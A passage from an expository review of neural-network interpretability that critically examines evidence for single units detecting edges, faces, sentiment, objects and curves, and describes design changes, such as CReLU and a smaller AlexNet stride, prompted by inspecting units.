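The first-layer units became edge detectors. Some second-layer units combined edges that lie along one line, and others combined edges that meet at a corner or junction. Lee and colleagues compared the second-layer units with cells in V2, the area of the visual cortex that receives input from the primary area, where edge-detecting cells are common. Ito and Komatsu had recorded how V2 cells in macaque monkeys responded to pairs of lines meeting at various angles. Lee and colleagues slid the same angles across the patch to find the position where each unit responded most, then measured the unit's response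 to every angle there. They left out units that responded most strongly to random blurry patterns.

The preferred angle was between 60 and 120 degrees for 17% of the units, compared with 22% of the monkeys' cells. In a network trained without the penalty, the figure was 2%, so training on natural images alone doesn't guarantee corner detectors. These percentages cover all the units that passed the filter rather than a few selected examples. The similarity to V2 is weaker evidence about the brain, and Lee and colleagues suggest that corners and junctions may simply be fundamental to the statistics of natural images.

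### Object parts

A patch of 14×14 pixels is too small to show an object. Lee, Grosse and colleagues (2009) moved to larger images in *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations* by making the network convolutional and adding a form of max-pooling that works in generative networks. They group the units of each channel into small blocks, such as 2×2. At most one unit per block can be on, and the block's pooling unit is on exactly when one of its units is on.

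The second layer again responded to contours and corners when trained on natural scenes. Object parts appeared when the researchers kept the first layer and trained new second and third layers on photographs from a single category of Caltech-101, a collection of labelled object photographs. They used up to 100 images per category, without marking where the object was. They drew each unit as a weighted sum of lower-layer filters. Second-layer units looked like parts of the object, and third-layer units looked like larger combinations of parts.

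To put a number on this, they trained one network on faces, one on motorbikes and one on cars, and tested how well each unit alone could pick out its network's category from the other two. Their measure was the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of images above a threshold that really show the category, and recall is the share of the category's images that lie above the threshold. The area summarises precision across all levels of recall, and a perfect detector scores 1. The averages over units were:

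| Layer | Faces | Motorbikes | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Second | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Third | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

If the three categories were equally common in the test, a unit unrelated to them would score about 0.33, so the first layer did little better than chance.

However, a network trained only on faces can hardly learn anything except parts of faces, so the choice of photographs provided some of the information that a label would. The researchers partly addressed this by training another network on a mixture of faces, cars, motorbikes and airplanes. For each unit, they took the images that activated it strongly and computed the entropy of their categories, which is 2 bits if all four are equally common and 0 if only one occurs. Entropy fell from layer to layer. Some second-layer units responded to parts that several categories share, while the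 third layer was more specific. This is better evidence that categories can emerge without labels, although the researchers still chose the four categories in the training images.

### Does depth make units more invariant?

A useful face detector should respond to faces and keep responding when a face moves or turns. Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, turned these two requirements into one score. They say a unit "fires" when its activation exceeds a threshold, which they set separately for each unit so that it fires on about 1% of random inputs. Let $f_i(x)$ be 1 if unit $i$ fires on input $x$ and 0 otherwise. The score is

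$$S(i) = \frac{L(i)}{G(i)}, \qquad L(i) = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z \in Z} \frac{1}{|T(z)|}\sum_{x \in T(z)} f_i(x)$$

$Z$ is a set of inputs that activate the unit almost maximally, and $T(z)$ contains slightly transformed versions of $z$. $L$ is how often the unit fires near its preferred inputs, and $G$ is how often it fires on random ones. A unit that fires on 20% of the transformed inputs and 1% of random ones scores 20. The highest possible score at that threshold is 100. Dividing by $G$ prevents a unit that is always on from looking perfectly invariant.

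Some tests used striped gratings that were shifted or rotated. Others used natural scenes filmed at 60 frames per second, with the same patch of the picture up to five frames earlier or later as the transformed version. The video tests covered changes that are hard to synthesise, such as an object turning in depth.

In stacked autoencoders, depth increased invariance surprisingly little. Goodfellow and colleagues trained 73 networks with different amounts of weight decay (a penalty on large weights), then retrained the best network of each depth 100 times from new random weights. They averaged the invariance scores of the top 20% of units in the deepest layer. This average rose with depth too consistently to be chance, but the gain was small compared with that from tuning sparsity and weight decay in a single layer. Deeper networks were also somewhat less invariant to shifts but more invariant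 to rotation.

Convolutional deep belief networks improved much more:

| Test | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Grating, shifted | 68.7 | 95.3 |
| Grating, rotated | 52.3 | 77.8 |
| Video, shifting scene | 15.2 | 23.0 |
| Video, object turning in depth | 10.7 | 19.3 |

Part of this comes from the design, since a pooling unit stays on when a pattern shifts within its block. Nobody designed the network to tolerate rotation in depth, where the score rose most in relative terms. But an object rotates only slightly in five frames, so much of the change in a small patch may be a shift, which pooling can tolerate.

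Goodfellow and colleagues also looked for units that were informative about the Caltech-101 categories, but none of their networks gave good results. They suspected that learning algorithms were not yet good enough to produce such units from natural images alone.

### The face unit

Two years later, some of the same researchers found one in a much larger network. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained an autoencoder with a billion connections on one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos, scaled to 200×200 pixels. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores in total. The researchers wanted to know whether something like a "grandmother neuron", a brain cell specific to one kind of object or even one person, could arise without labels.

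The network has three groups of three layers. The first layer of each group applies filters to small regions of its input, with separate weights at every position. The second pools neighbouring filter outputs by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. The third normalises local contrast by subtracting a weighted average of nearby activations and dividing by a measure of how strong they are. Training minimises the error in reconstructing each group's input, plus a sparseness penalty on the pooling units.

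The test set contained 37,000 images, of which 13,026 came from a collection of face photographs and the rest showed random objects from ImageNet. For every unit in the network, Le and colleagues tried 20 thresholds between its lowest and highest activation and recorded the best accuracy at separating faces from other images. They did the same for several alternatives. The table gives the best unit or filter of each kind.

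| Detector | Accuracy on faces |
|---|---|
| Calling every image "not a face" | 64.8% |
| Same network before training | 67.0% |
| Ordinary autoencoder, six layers | 70.9% |
| First layer of the trained network | 71.0% |
| Ordinary autoencoder, three layers | 72.3% |
| K-means, a standard clustering method | 72.5% |
| Best of 100,000 image patches used as templates | 74.0% |
| Network trained without contrast normalisation | 78.5% |
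| Full network | 81.7% |

The best unit was much more accurate than the simpler methods, but it still misclassified about 6,800 images, roughly half as many as a detector that never reports a face. The same procedure found a unit that detected cat faces with about 75% accuracy and one that detected human bodies with about 77%. The best templates reached about 67% and 68%, respectively.

Le and colleagues also visualised the units. The 48 test images that most activated the face unit, and an image synthesised by activation maximisation, both suggested that it detects faces. To test invariance, they shifted and scaled ten face images and used ten sequences of heads turning in depth. On average, the unit kept responding over a range of positions, sizes and viewing angles. Ten faces is a small sample, however, and the response could collapse for some faces even if the average stays high.

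### How much of the score is selection?

Le and colleagues chose the unit and its threshold using the same images they scored it on, so the 81.7% accuracy is somewhat optimistic. Luck can't explain much of it, though, because with 37,000 images, even the best of a million units unrelated to the images' content would beat always answering "not a face" by well under one percentage point.

A search through many units can also find one that happens to separate the two sets of images by responding to something other than faces. The faces came from a different collection from the other images, so framing or background might have helped. Without any training, the best of 100,000 templates reached 74%, though some of those image patches presumably showed faces. The baselines are a fair comparison in one respect, because they also report the best of many candidates.

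In the most informative control, Le and colleagues ran a standard face detector over the training images, discarded every image in which it found a face, and retrained the network. The best unit's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 72.5%, even though the architecture, test set and method of choosing a unit stayed the same. Seeing faces during training therefore made a large difference, so choosing the best unit can't alone explain the original accuracy. The body unit is also useful evidence, since its positive and negative test images came from the same collection.

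None of this shows that the network uses the face unit for anything. Le and colleagues did find that the learned weights as a whole improved classification. When they added classifiers on top and trained the network to recognise about 22,000 ImageNet categories, accuracy was 15.8%, compared with 13.6% when they started from random weights. They did not test how much the face unit contributed to this improvement.

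### Quotation marks and line lengths

Text offers another way to train without labels, because the next character serves as the right answer. The networks in these experiments were recurrent, meaning that they read one character at a time and carry their hidden activations forward. In a long short-term memory network (LSTM), each unit has a memory cell whose value $c_t$ after character $t$ is

$$c_t = f_t\, c_{t-1} + i_t\, g_t$$

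The forget gate $f_t$ and the input gate $i_t$ lie between 0 and 1, and $g_t$ is a candidate value between −1 and 1. The network computes all three from the current input and its previous state. If the forget gate stays at 1 and the input gate at 0, the cell keeps its value indefinitely.

In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015) trained recurrent networks on *War and Peace* and on the source code of the Linux kernel. They coloured each character according to a cell's value and looked for cells with a recognisable pattern. One cell was active only inside quotation marks. Another started high at the beginning of each line and fell with each character until the next line break. A forget gate of 0.98 would have this effect, shrinking a value of 1 to about 0.24 after 70 characters, roughly the length of a line in their copy of the novel. In the code,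 some cells were active inside comments, and the value of another rose with the depth of indentation.

The quotation cell tracked a quotation for about 230 characters, although training passed error signals back through only 100. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells first learn to track shorter quotations and then generalise to longer ones.

They found these cells by inspection and didn't report how many cells had no clear pattern. They also didn't ablate any. Their evidence that the network keeps track of such things comes from comparing its predictions with those of a model that sees only the last 20 characters. The LSTM was much better at predicting line breaks in the novel. For closing braces in the code, it had only a slight advantage when the opening brace was within 20 characters, but a clear one beyond that. The network must therefore carry this information forward. The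 line-length cell plausibly holds some of it, but other cells may hold the same information.

### The sentiment unit

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a similar network with one layer of 4,096 units to predict the next byte (usually one character) of 82 million Amazon product reviews. They then ran labelled reviews through the network and trained logistic regression, a simple classifier, to tell positive from negative reviews using the final cell values. The classifier was trained with a penalty that favours using few inputs, and it gave one unit a conspicuously large weight.

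On IMDB film reviews, the distribution of this unit's values had two separate peaks, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A single threshold on the unit classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, while a classifier that used all 4,096 units reached 92.88%. From this small difference, Radford and colleagues concluded that this unit holds almost all of the network's information about sentiment.

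They also held the unit at a fixed value while the network generated text. At 1 the reviews came out positive, and at −1 they came out mostly negative. Some of the negative reviews still contained praise, perhaps because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. This is direct evidence that the unit influences what the network writes, and there is no such evidence for the face unit or the quotation cell. But it comes from a handful of printed samples, with no measurement of how often the intervention worked.

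### Deleting the sentiment unit

The inference about "almost all the information" doesn't follow, because one unit can be nearly as good as all of them together even if the others contain the same information. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) tested this in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* by training classifiers on all the units, on all except the sentiment unit, and on the sentiment unit alone. They used three sets of short reviews (SST and MR for films, CR for products) and the longer IMDB reviews.

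| Units given to the classifier | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Sentiment unit only | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Deleting the unit lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 percentage points, and accuracy on SST rose slightly. The unit alone was nearly as accurate as the full set on IMDB, the dataset behind the original claim, but about three points less accurate on the short reviews. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on SST, each with 100 randomly chosen units, and most were more accurate than the sentiment unit alone. Information about sentiment is therefore spread widely through the network.

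When Donnelly and Roegiest retrained the language model from scratch, a single strongly predictive unit appeared again, this time with its sign reversed. Researchers at Nvidia had found the same in their own reproduction, so the unit was not an accident of one training run.

However, they removed the unit only from the list of numbers given to the classifier and then trained a new classifier, so the language model still had the unit while it read each review. In a recurrent network, every unit can receive signals from every other unit at the next character, so some of the sentiment information in the remaining 4,095 units may have come from the sentiment unit. The experiment shows that sentiment isn't stored in only one place, but not whether the model relies on that unit when predicting text. Neither paper reports a direct test, which would ablate the unit while the model reads and measure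 how much worse its predictions of the next byte become.

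## What do units detect in networks trained with labels?

Training with labels rewards a network for making distinctions that people chose in advance. As we might expect, its units are generally easier to name than those of a network trained without labels. It is harder to say how many units we can justifiably name, because the count depends heavily on the test we use.

### From edges to whole objects

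Zeiler and Fergus made perhaps the best-known pictures of units in a classifier, using the deconvnet, which projects an activation back to the pixels that caused it. They showed a random subset of the channels in each layer rather than choosing the clearest ones.

First-layer channels respond to edges and colours, and second-layer channels respond to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Third-layer channels respond to textures, such as mesh, and to printed text. Fourth-layer channels respond to more class-specific features, such as dogs' faces and birds' legs. Some fifth-layer channels respond to whole objects in many poses, including keyboards and dogs, while others respond to things such as grass in the background.

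The pictures of upper-layer channels also took longer to settle, at 40 to 50 passes through the training set compared with a few for the lower layers.

When Zeiler and Fergus tested the projections by covering parts of an image with a grey square, they also recorded the probability the network gave to the correct class. In a photograph of a pomeranian with a ball, the projection showed the dog's face. Covering the face lowered both the channel's activation and the probability of "pomeranian", and the network's answer changed to "tennis ball".

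In one of the two other photographs, which showed a car, the strongest channel responded to the text on the car, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. In the other, which showed people with a dog, the strongest channel responded to the faces, but the classifier was most sensitive to the dog. So the pattern that the strongest channel prefers is not always what matters most for the classifier's answer.

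They also covered the same part of the face in five photographs of dogs and compared the resulting changes in a whole layer. In the fifth layer, the changes were more consistent across dogs when the square hid an eye or the nose than when it hid a random part. This suggests that the layer represents those parts similarly in different dogs, though the test used only five photographs. In the seventh layer, the difference had almost disappeared.

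### Object detectors in a network trained on scenes

Dog detectors in an ImageNet classifier are not very surprising, because ImageNet has many animal categories. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) studied a network trained without object labels. They trained the AlexNet architecture on 2.4 million photographs from Places, a dataset with 205 scene categories such as bedrooms and art galleries, and compared it with the same architecture trained on ImageNet.

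To find which part of each image a unit responded to, they first covered a patch of 11×11 pixels, measured how much the unit's activation changed, and repeated this at about 5,000 positions. Averaging the results over the images that activated the unit most gave its effective receptive field. In the last convolutional layer this was about 72 pixels across, although the architecture would allow 195.

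They then showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, the 60 image regions that most activated a unit. The workers described in their own words what the regions had in common, marked the ones that didn't fit, and assigned the concept to one of six types, from simple colours to whole scenes. Each set also contained three images that barely activated the unit, and workers had to reject these before they could submit their answers.

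A unit's precision is the percentage of its 60 strongest images that fit the description. When Zhou and colleagues compared layers, they set a threshold of 75%, which about 60% of the units in each layer exceeded. At that threshold, up to 15 of the 60 images can show something else, and precision doesn't cover weaker activations.

Zhou and colleagues report that 141 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer, or 55%, detected objects. Fifteen detected buildings, nine detected people at different sizes or doing different things, and six each detected a particular kind of lamp.

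The network seems to have learned mainly the objects that help to tell scenes apart. Zhou and colleagues studied this using 8,220 photographs in which people had outlined every object. The number of units for an object had a correlation of 0.84 with the number of scene categories for which it was the most informative clue, but only 0.54 with how often it appeared.

In another experiment that supports this, Zhou and colleagues removed objects from each photograph one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal least lowered the network's score for the correct scene, until the network got the scene wrong. Just before that point, the bed was still present in 87% of bedrooms, but a wall in only 28%.

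This is good evidence that object detectors can arise without object labels. But the choice of scene labels still encouraged object detection, because detecting beds and paintings helps distinguish bedrooms from art galleries.

### Network Dissection, step by step

Asking people about every unit becomes impractical in large networks. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the labelling with a dataset called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts. They include objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and 11 colours. For most concepts other than scenes and textures, the dataset records exactly which pixels show them. The method treats each unit as an attempt to mark those pixels:

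1. Run every image through the network and collect the activations of unit $k$ at all positions. Find the threshold $T_k$ that only 0.5% of them exceed.
2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the image, filling in the values between cells by interpolation. Mark the pixels where the result reaches $T_k$, and call this area $M_k(x)$.
3. For each concept $c$, compare the marked area with the labelled area $L_c(x)$ by dividing the pixels in both by the pixels in either. This is the intersection over union:

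$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

4. Give the unit the name of its highest-scoring concept, and count it as a detector if the score is above 0.04.

Suppose a unit's marked area adds up to 1,000 pixels, the concept covers 4,000, and 300 pixels are in both. The union is 1,000 + 4,000 − 300 = 4,700 pixels and the score is 300/4,700 = 0.064, which passes. Yet 70% of the area where the unit is most active shows something else, and 92.5% of the concept's pixels lie outside that area.

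The required overlap can be even smaller. If the unit and the concept each cover 1,000 pixels, an overlap of 77 pixels is enough.

Part of this leniency follows from the first step, which marks only 1,000 pixels. Even if all of them fell inside the 4,000-pixel concept, the unit would score just 0.25. The score of 0.064 is far above chance. If 1,000 pixels are 0.5% of the dataset, the concept covers 2% of it, so an unrelated unit would share about 20 pixels with the concept and score 0.004. Passing therefore shows a real association between unit and concept, but "detector" is a strong word for such a unit.

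Even good examples have modest scores. The highest-scoring unit that Bau and colleagues display on the project's website responds to trains and scores 0.293. The two units shown for houses in the same network score 0.142 and 0.087.

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) tested units that Network Dissection had labelled as object detectors in two classifiers, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. The units missed many images that contained the object and responded to many that didn't. This test is harder than Network Dissection's, because a unit can mark the right pixels when it is most active and still be a poor guide to whether an image contains the object. But readers probably take "object detector" to mean a unit that passes the harder test.

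Bau and colleagues found that changing the cut-off changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. I would therefore put more weight on comparisons between networks than on any single count.

 

### How many units pass

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the same work, also reports human judgements of the units. Raters looked at the top image patches for each unit of the scene-trained AlexNet and judged whether another person's description was valid. The table counts the units whose descriptions were judged valid, by the type of concept described.

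| Type of concept | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| All interpretable units | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |

The broad sequence from colours to objects matches the deconvnet pictures, but the layers overlap much more than those pictures suggest. The third layer already has 109 object units, and the fifth still has 35 units for colours and textures.

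The raters also voted on Network Dissection's automatic labels for these interpretable units, without knowing which labels came from people. They accepted 37% of the automatic labels in the first layer and 71% in the fifth, where the method works best. They accepted 82% and 91% of the human descriptions in the same layers.

*Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, by Zhou, Bau and Torralba, gives counts of object detectors alone for the last convolutional layer of two architectures. That layer has 256 units in AlexNet and 2,048 in ResNet-152.

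| Network | Training data | Object detectors | Share of units | Different objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 49 | 19% | 21 |
| AlexNet | Places | 81 | 32% | 40 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 858 | 42% | 75 |
| ResNet-152 | Places | 774 | 38% | 84 |

For the last convolutional layer of the same architecture trained on scenes, the workers' descriptions in 2014 gave 141 object units, the later human check gave 114, and Network Dissection gave 81. The counts differ largely because the counting methods differ.

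In both architectures, training on scenes produces detectors for more kinds of object than training on ImageNet. The deeper network has far more detectors, but many are duplicates. Its ImageNet version has about 11 units per object, compared with two or three in AlexNet. Counting all types of concept, the extended study finds that ResNet detects the most different concepts, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, though it notes that this measure may favour large networks.

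Tripling AlexNet's last convolutional layer to 768 units produced many more detectors, with accuracy about half a percentage point lower. But widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few new concepts.

### How the training task shapes the units

Zhou and colleagues also used Network Dissection to examine 12 networks trained without labels, on self-supervised tasks in which the data itself provides the right answer. The tasks included restoring the colours of a grey photograph, reordering shuffled pieces of an image, and predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. These networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors, and none came close to the networks trained with labels on ImageNet or Places.

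The detectors they did have often suited the task. The colouring network, which received only grey images, had almost no colour detectors. The sound network had some for people and cars, which make noise. But a network trained to write captions for photographs developed many object detectors. Captions are a form of label, but they don't require a list of categories.

These self-supervised methods date from 2015 to 2017 and mostly used AlexNet, so the gap may not hold for later ones.

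Object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each, roughly one pass through Places. Some units changed what they detected during training, including one that switched from roads to cars and another from roads to airplanes.

Retraining a network on a different task shows how much a unit's concept depends on the labels. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the ImageNet network on scenes, 139 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer kept their concept and 117 changed. A white dog detector became a waterfall detector, and two other dog detectors came to detect horses and cows. Of the units that changed, 47 still responded to a similar shape, 31 to a similar texture and 18 to similar colours. This suggests that "white dog" was an incomplete description of the first unit, which probably responded to a white, streaky texture that waterfalls share.

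Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*, used records from a hospital emergency department to study TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables. They looked for neurons whose activation was statistically associated with a diagnosis and more specific to it than chance would explain. Fewer than 1% of the neurons met both criteria.

This is much lower than the counts for image networks, but the test was much stricter, and the network predicted outcomes such as death or admission, not diagnoses. The neurons were also coordinates of each layer's output rather than units read just after a nonlinearity, so there is less reason to expect them to correspond to single concepts.

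### Concepts that nobody listed

Network Dissection can find only the concepts someone thought to include. Zhou and colleagues accept this, and give the example of a unit that detects the corner of a room, which has no label in Broden. The method would also miss a unit that detects the legs of wooden stools, because the unit would cover too little of the area labelled "chair".

Choosing labels from a list can also give a unit the wrong name. Human raters said one fourth-layer unit detected windows, but its automatic label was "chequered". The label also depends on the threshold. At the usual 0.5%, one unit matched paintings and another matched horses, but at a looser threshold both best matched the colour brown.

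The counts can be too low because the list is incomplete, or too high because the cut-off is lenient. The open-ended descriptions from 2014 avoid the fixed list, but they favour whatever fits into a short phrase. People who have to find a theme in 60 pictures may also find one that the unit doesn't respond to.

Another approach is to form a hypothesis about a few units and test it in as many ways as possible. The fullest example is *Curve Detectors* (2020), in which Cammarata and colleagues studied a family of units in an early layer of GoogLeNet. They claimed that each unit detects curved lines and edges in one particular orientation. Together with related work by the same group, they offered several kinds of evidence:

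- Activation maximisation produces images full of curves in the expected orientation.
- Photographs that activate a unit strongly usually contain such a curve.
- Artificially drawn curves also activate the unit, and its response falls as they turn away from the preferred orientation.
- As a curve rotates, one unit's response fades while that of the next unit in the family grows.
- The unit's weights combine earlier detectors of lines and edges along the path of a curve.
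- Units in later layers use the curve detectors to build circles and other rounded shapes.
- Weights that the researchers set by hand, following this explanation, produce units that behave similarly.

The seven tests have different weaknesses, so it is hard to think of another explanation that would fit all the results. Photographs of curves might share some other property, which drawn curves on a plain background would lack. Synthetic images might reflect the choice of prior, which doesn't affect the weights. However, the tests take a great deal of work for a handful of units, and a curve is much simpler to draw and rotate than a dog.

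In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh and colleagues (2021) studied CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images from the internet with their captions. They found units with meanings that few people would have predicted. One unit in the image-processing half of CLIP responds to photographs of spiders, drawings of the comic-book hero Spider-Man, and images of the written word "spider". Others respond to photographs of a particular public figure, drawings of that person, and the person's written name.

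The photograph, the drawing and the name appear with similar kinds of captions but have almost no shapes or textures in common, so these units can't be detecting a visual pattern the way a curve detector does. Reading words as well as objects can also mislead CLIP. When Goh and colleagues stuck a paper label with the word "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod.

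## How has looking at units changed the design of networks?

Pictures of units can reveal faults as well as concepts. A filter that has learned nothing, or a grid that runs through every feature map, may point to a fixable design choice. Researchers have acted on such signs several times since 2013, and the new networks usually performed better. But a redesign often changes several things at once, so it can be hard to tell whether removing the visible fault caused the improvement.

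### The first layer of AlexNet

AlexNet's first layer applies filters of 11×11 pixels at every fourth pixel (a stride of 4). Zeiler and Fergus visualised these filters and used the deconvnet to visualise the second layer. The first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns, with few in between, and some were "dead", apparently meaning that they had learned no clear pattern. The second-layer visualisations contained artefacts that Zeiler and Fergus attributed to aliasing caused by the large stride.

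Aliasing occurs when samples lie too far apart to follow a pattern. Suppose an image contains stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, and a first-layer filter matches them. As the filter moves across the image, its weighted sum also rises and falls every 5 pixels. Write the sum at position $x$ as $\cos(2\pi x/5)$ and compare it with the sum for much broader stripes that repeat every 20 pixels. With a stride of 4, the layer records these values:

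| Position | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes every 5 pixels | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 |
| Stripes every 20 pixels | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 |

The two rows are identical, so the channel passes on a broad wave that isn't in the photograph. To record a pattern correctly, a layer needs more than two samples per repeat. A stride of 4 works only for patterns that repeat every 8 pixels or more, while a stride of 2 works down to about 4 pixels. A stride of 2 takes 2.5 samples per repeat of the 5-pixel stripes, so they keep their true width.

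Zeiler and Fergus reduced the first-layer filters to 7×7 pixels and the stride to 2. The new first layer had more distinctive filters and fewer dead ones, and the aliasing artefacts disappeared from the second-layer pictures. On the ImageNet validation set, top-1 error (the share of images for which the network's first answer is wrong) and top-5 error (the share for which its first five answers are all wrong) also fell.

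| Network | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, as retrained by Zeiler and Fergus | 40.5% | 18.1% |
| Redesigned network | 38.4% | 16.5% |
| Redesigned network with wider layers 3 to 5 | 37.5% | 16.0% |

The baseline is sound, with results within about 0.2 percentage points of AlexNet's published ones. The improvement is large compared with those from other changes to AlexNet. Doubling the width of the last two hidden layers lowered top-1 error by 0.5 points, and so did deleting one of them. The new network's error on the training images was also 2 points lower, so the improvement does not come only from less overfitting.

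It is unclear whether the smaller filters and stride caused the improvement, because Zeiler and Fergus changed other things too. AlexNet's designers had split it across two graphics processors, so many units in layers 3 to 5 had no connections to units on the other processor. The new network has all of these connections. Its second layer also has a stride of 2, presumably to keep the later feature maps from growing.

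Zeiler and Fergus made another change after looking at the first-layer filters during training and seeing that a few had grown to dominate the rest. They began to shrink any filter whose weights had a root mean square above 0.1, and they call this step crucial.

The results include no network with 7×7 filters and a stride of 4, or with 11×11 filters and a stride of 2. The whole set of changes lowered the error, and the pictures show that the aliasing went away, but it is unknown how much of the improvement came from removing the aliasing. Widening layers 3 to 5, which had nothing to do with the pictures, lowered top-1 error by another 0.9 points.

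An engineer who knew the sampling rule could have predicted some aliasing from the stride alone. The pictures added evidence that aliasing reached the second layer even after training, which could have taught the filters to avoid it.

### Did later networks keep the new first layer?

Later networks moved away from the stride of 4 in AlexNet's first layer but replaced it in different ways. ResNet, the very deep classifier that became a standard starting point after 2015, begins with a 7×7 convolution and a stride of 2. VGG, from 2014, uses 3×3 filters with a stride of 1 from the first layer onwards. Three such layers together cover 7×7 pixels and use 27 weights for each pair of channels, compared with 49 for a single 7×7 layer.

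ResNet kept the 7×7 layer, but that does not prove it is the best choice either. Designers tend to keep parts that work well enough, and ResNet's main innovation did not involve this layer.

Vision transformers, which have since replaced convolutional networks for many tasks, went in the opposite direction, towards longer strides. They typically cut an image into non-overlapping squares 14 or 16 pixels wide and turn each square into a token, which amounts to a stride of the same length. A 14×14 colour square contains 588 values, and a large model represents it with 1,024 numbers, so a long stride doesn't have to lose detail if the channels together record what is in each square.

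### Filters in opposite pairs

AlexNet's first layer prompted another redesign three years later. Shang, Sohn and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units*, noticed that its filters tend to come in pairs, each filter light where its partner is dark. To measure this, they scaled every filter $\phi_i$ to length 1 and looked for the filter most opposed to it:

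$$\mu_i = \min_j \; \phi_i \cdot \phi_j$$

A value of −1 means that a filter has an exact opposite. In the first layer the values were clearly negative, whereas those for random filters were close to zero. This difference shrank from layer to layer.

The ReLU offers an explanation. If a filter's weighted sum is −3, the ReLU outputs 0, and the layer loses the information that the image strongly matched the filter's negative. A second filter with all its signs reversed gets a sum of 3 and keeps that information, but the network has then used two filters for one pattern. Shang and colleagues replaced the ReLU with a function that returns both halves, the concatenated ReLU or CReLU:

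$$\mathrm{CReLU}(a) = \big(\mathrm{relu}(a),\ \mathrm{relu}(-a)\big)$$

A filter whose sum is −3 now outputs (0, 3), and one whose sum is 3 outputs (3, 0). Since each filter has two outputs, a layer of the same width needs half as many filters.

The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. They also varied the number of filters. The table gives the average test error over ten training runs.

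| Network | Weights | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.4 million | 10.20% | 38.52% |
| ReLU, twice as many filters | 5.6 million | 9.87% | 36.73% |
| CReLU | 2.8 million | 9.39% | 33.76% |
| CReLU, half as many filters | 0.7 million | 9.44% | 36.20% |

The network in the last row is the most useful control. It has as many outputs per layer as the original and half as many weights, yet it makes fewer errors. It also does slightly better than the ReLU network with eight times as many weights. Extra size can't explain these results, so the evidence is much stronger than in the AlexNet case.

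Results on ImageNet also fit the original observation. In a network similar to AlexNet, using CReLU in the first four layers lowered top-1 error from 41.81% to 39.82%. Using CReLU in every layer, with half as many filters, lowered the error only to 40.93%. If CReLU helps by replacing opposite pairs, it should help less in deeper layers, which have fewer of them. Shang and colleagues found that the pairs had disappeared from the first four layers of their best network.

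The reason for the improvement is less certain. On CIFAR-10, a single CReLU network made more errors than the ReLU network on its training images (4.23% compared with 1.09%) but fewer on the test images (8.43% compared with 9.17%). Shang and colleagues suggest that this reduced overfitting may account for some of the benefit, in which case CReLU helps partly for a reason unrelated to wasted filters.

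Shang and colleagues also used a measurement on units, the invariance score that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2009, to decide where to put CReLU. In the ImageNet network, the score peaked in layers 1, 4 and 7, so they built a version with CReLU in only those layers. It had the lowest error of all (35.70%) when they averaged its answers over ten crops of each image, but not when they used only the central crop. They didn't compare it with a network that had CReLU in three other layers, so the low error may not have depended on choosing the layers where the score peaked.

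The idea can also be reached without inspecting units. Shang and colleagues mention three other groups that independently proposed similar functions at about the same time, one of which presented its version as inspired by biology.

### Units that draw artefacts

The clearest evidence about single units comes from an image generator. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into an image, and the discriminator learns to tell generated images from real photographs. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) studied a generator whose images sometimes had obvious faults.

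Researchers displayed, for each of the 512 units in one layer, the ten images out of 1,000 generated ones that activated it most. In about ten minutes, they found 20 units whose images contained noticeable artefacts. Setting these units to zero removed the artefacts and left the rest of the picture largely unchanged.

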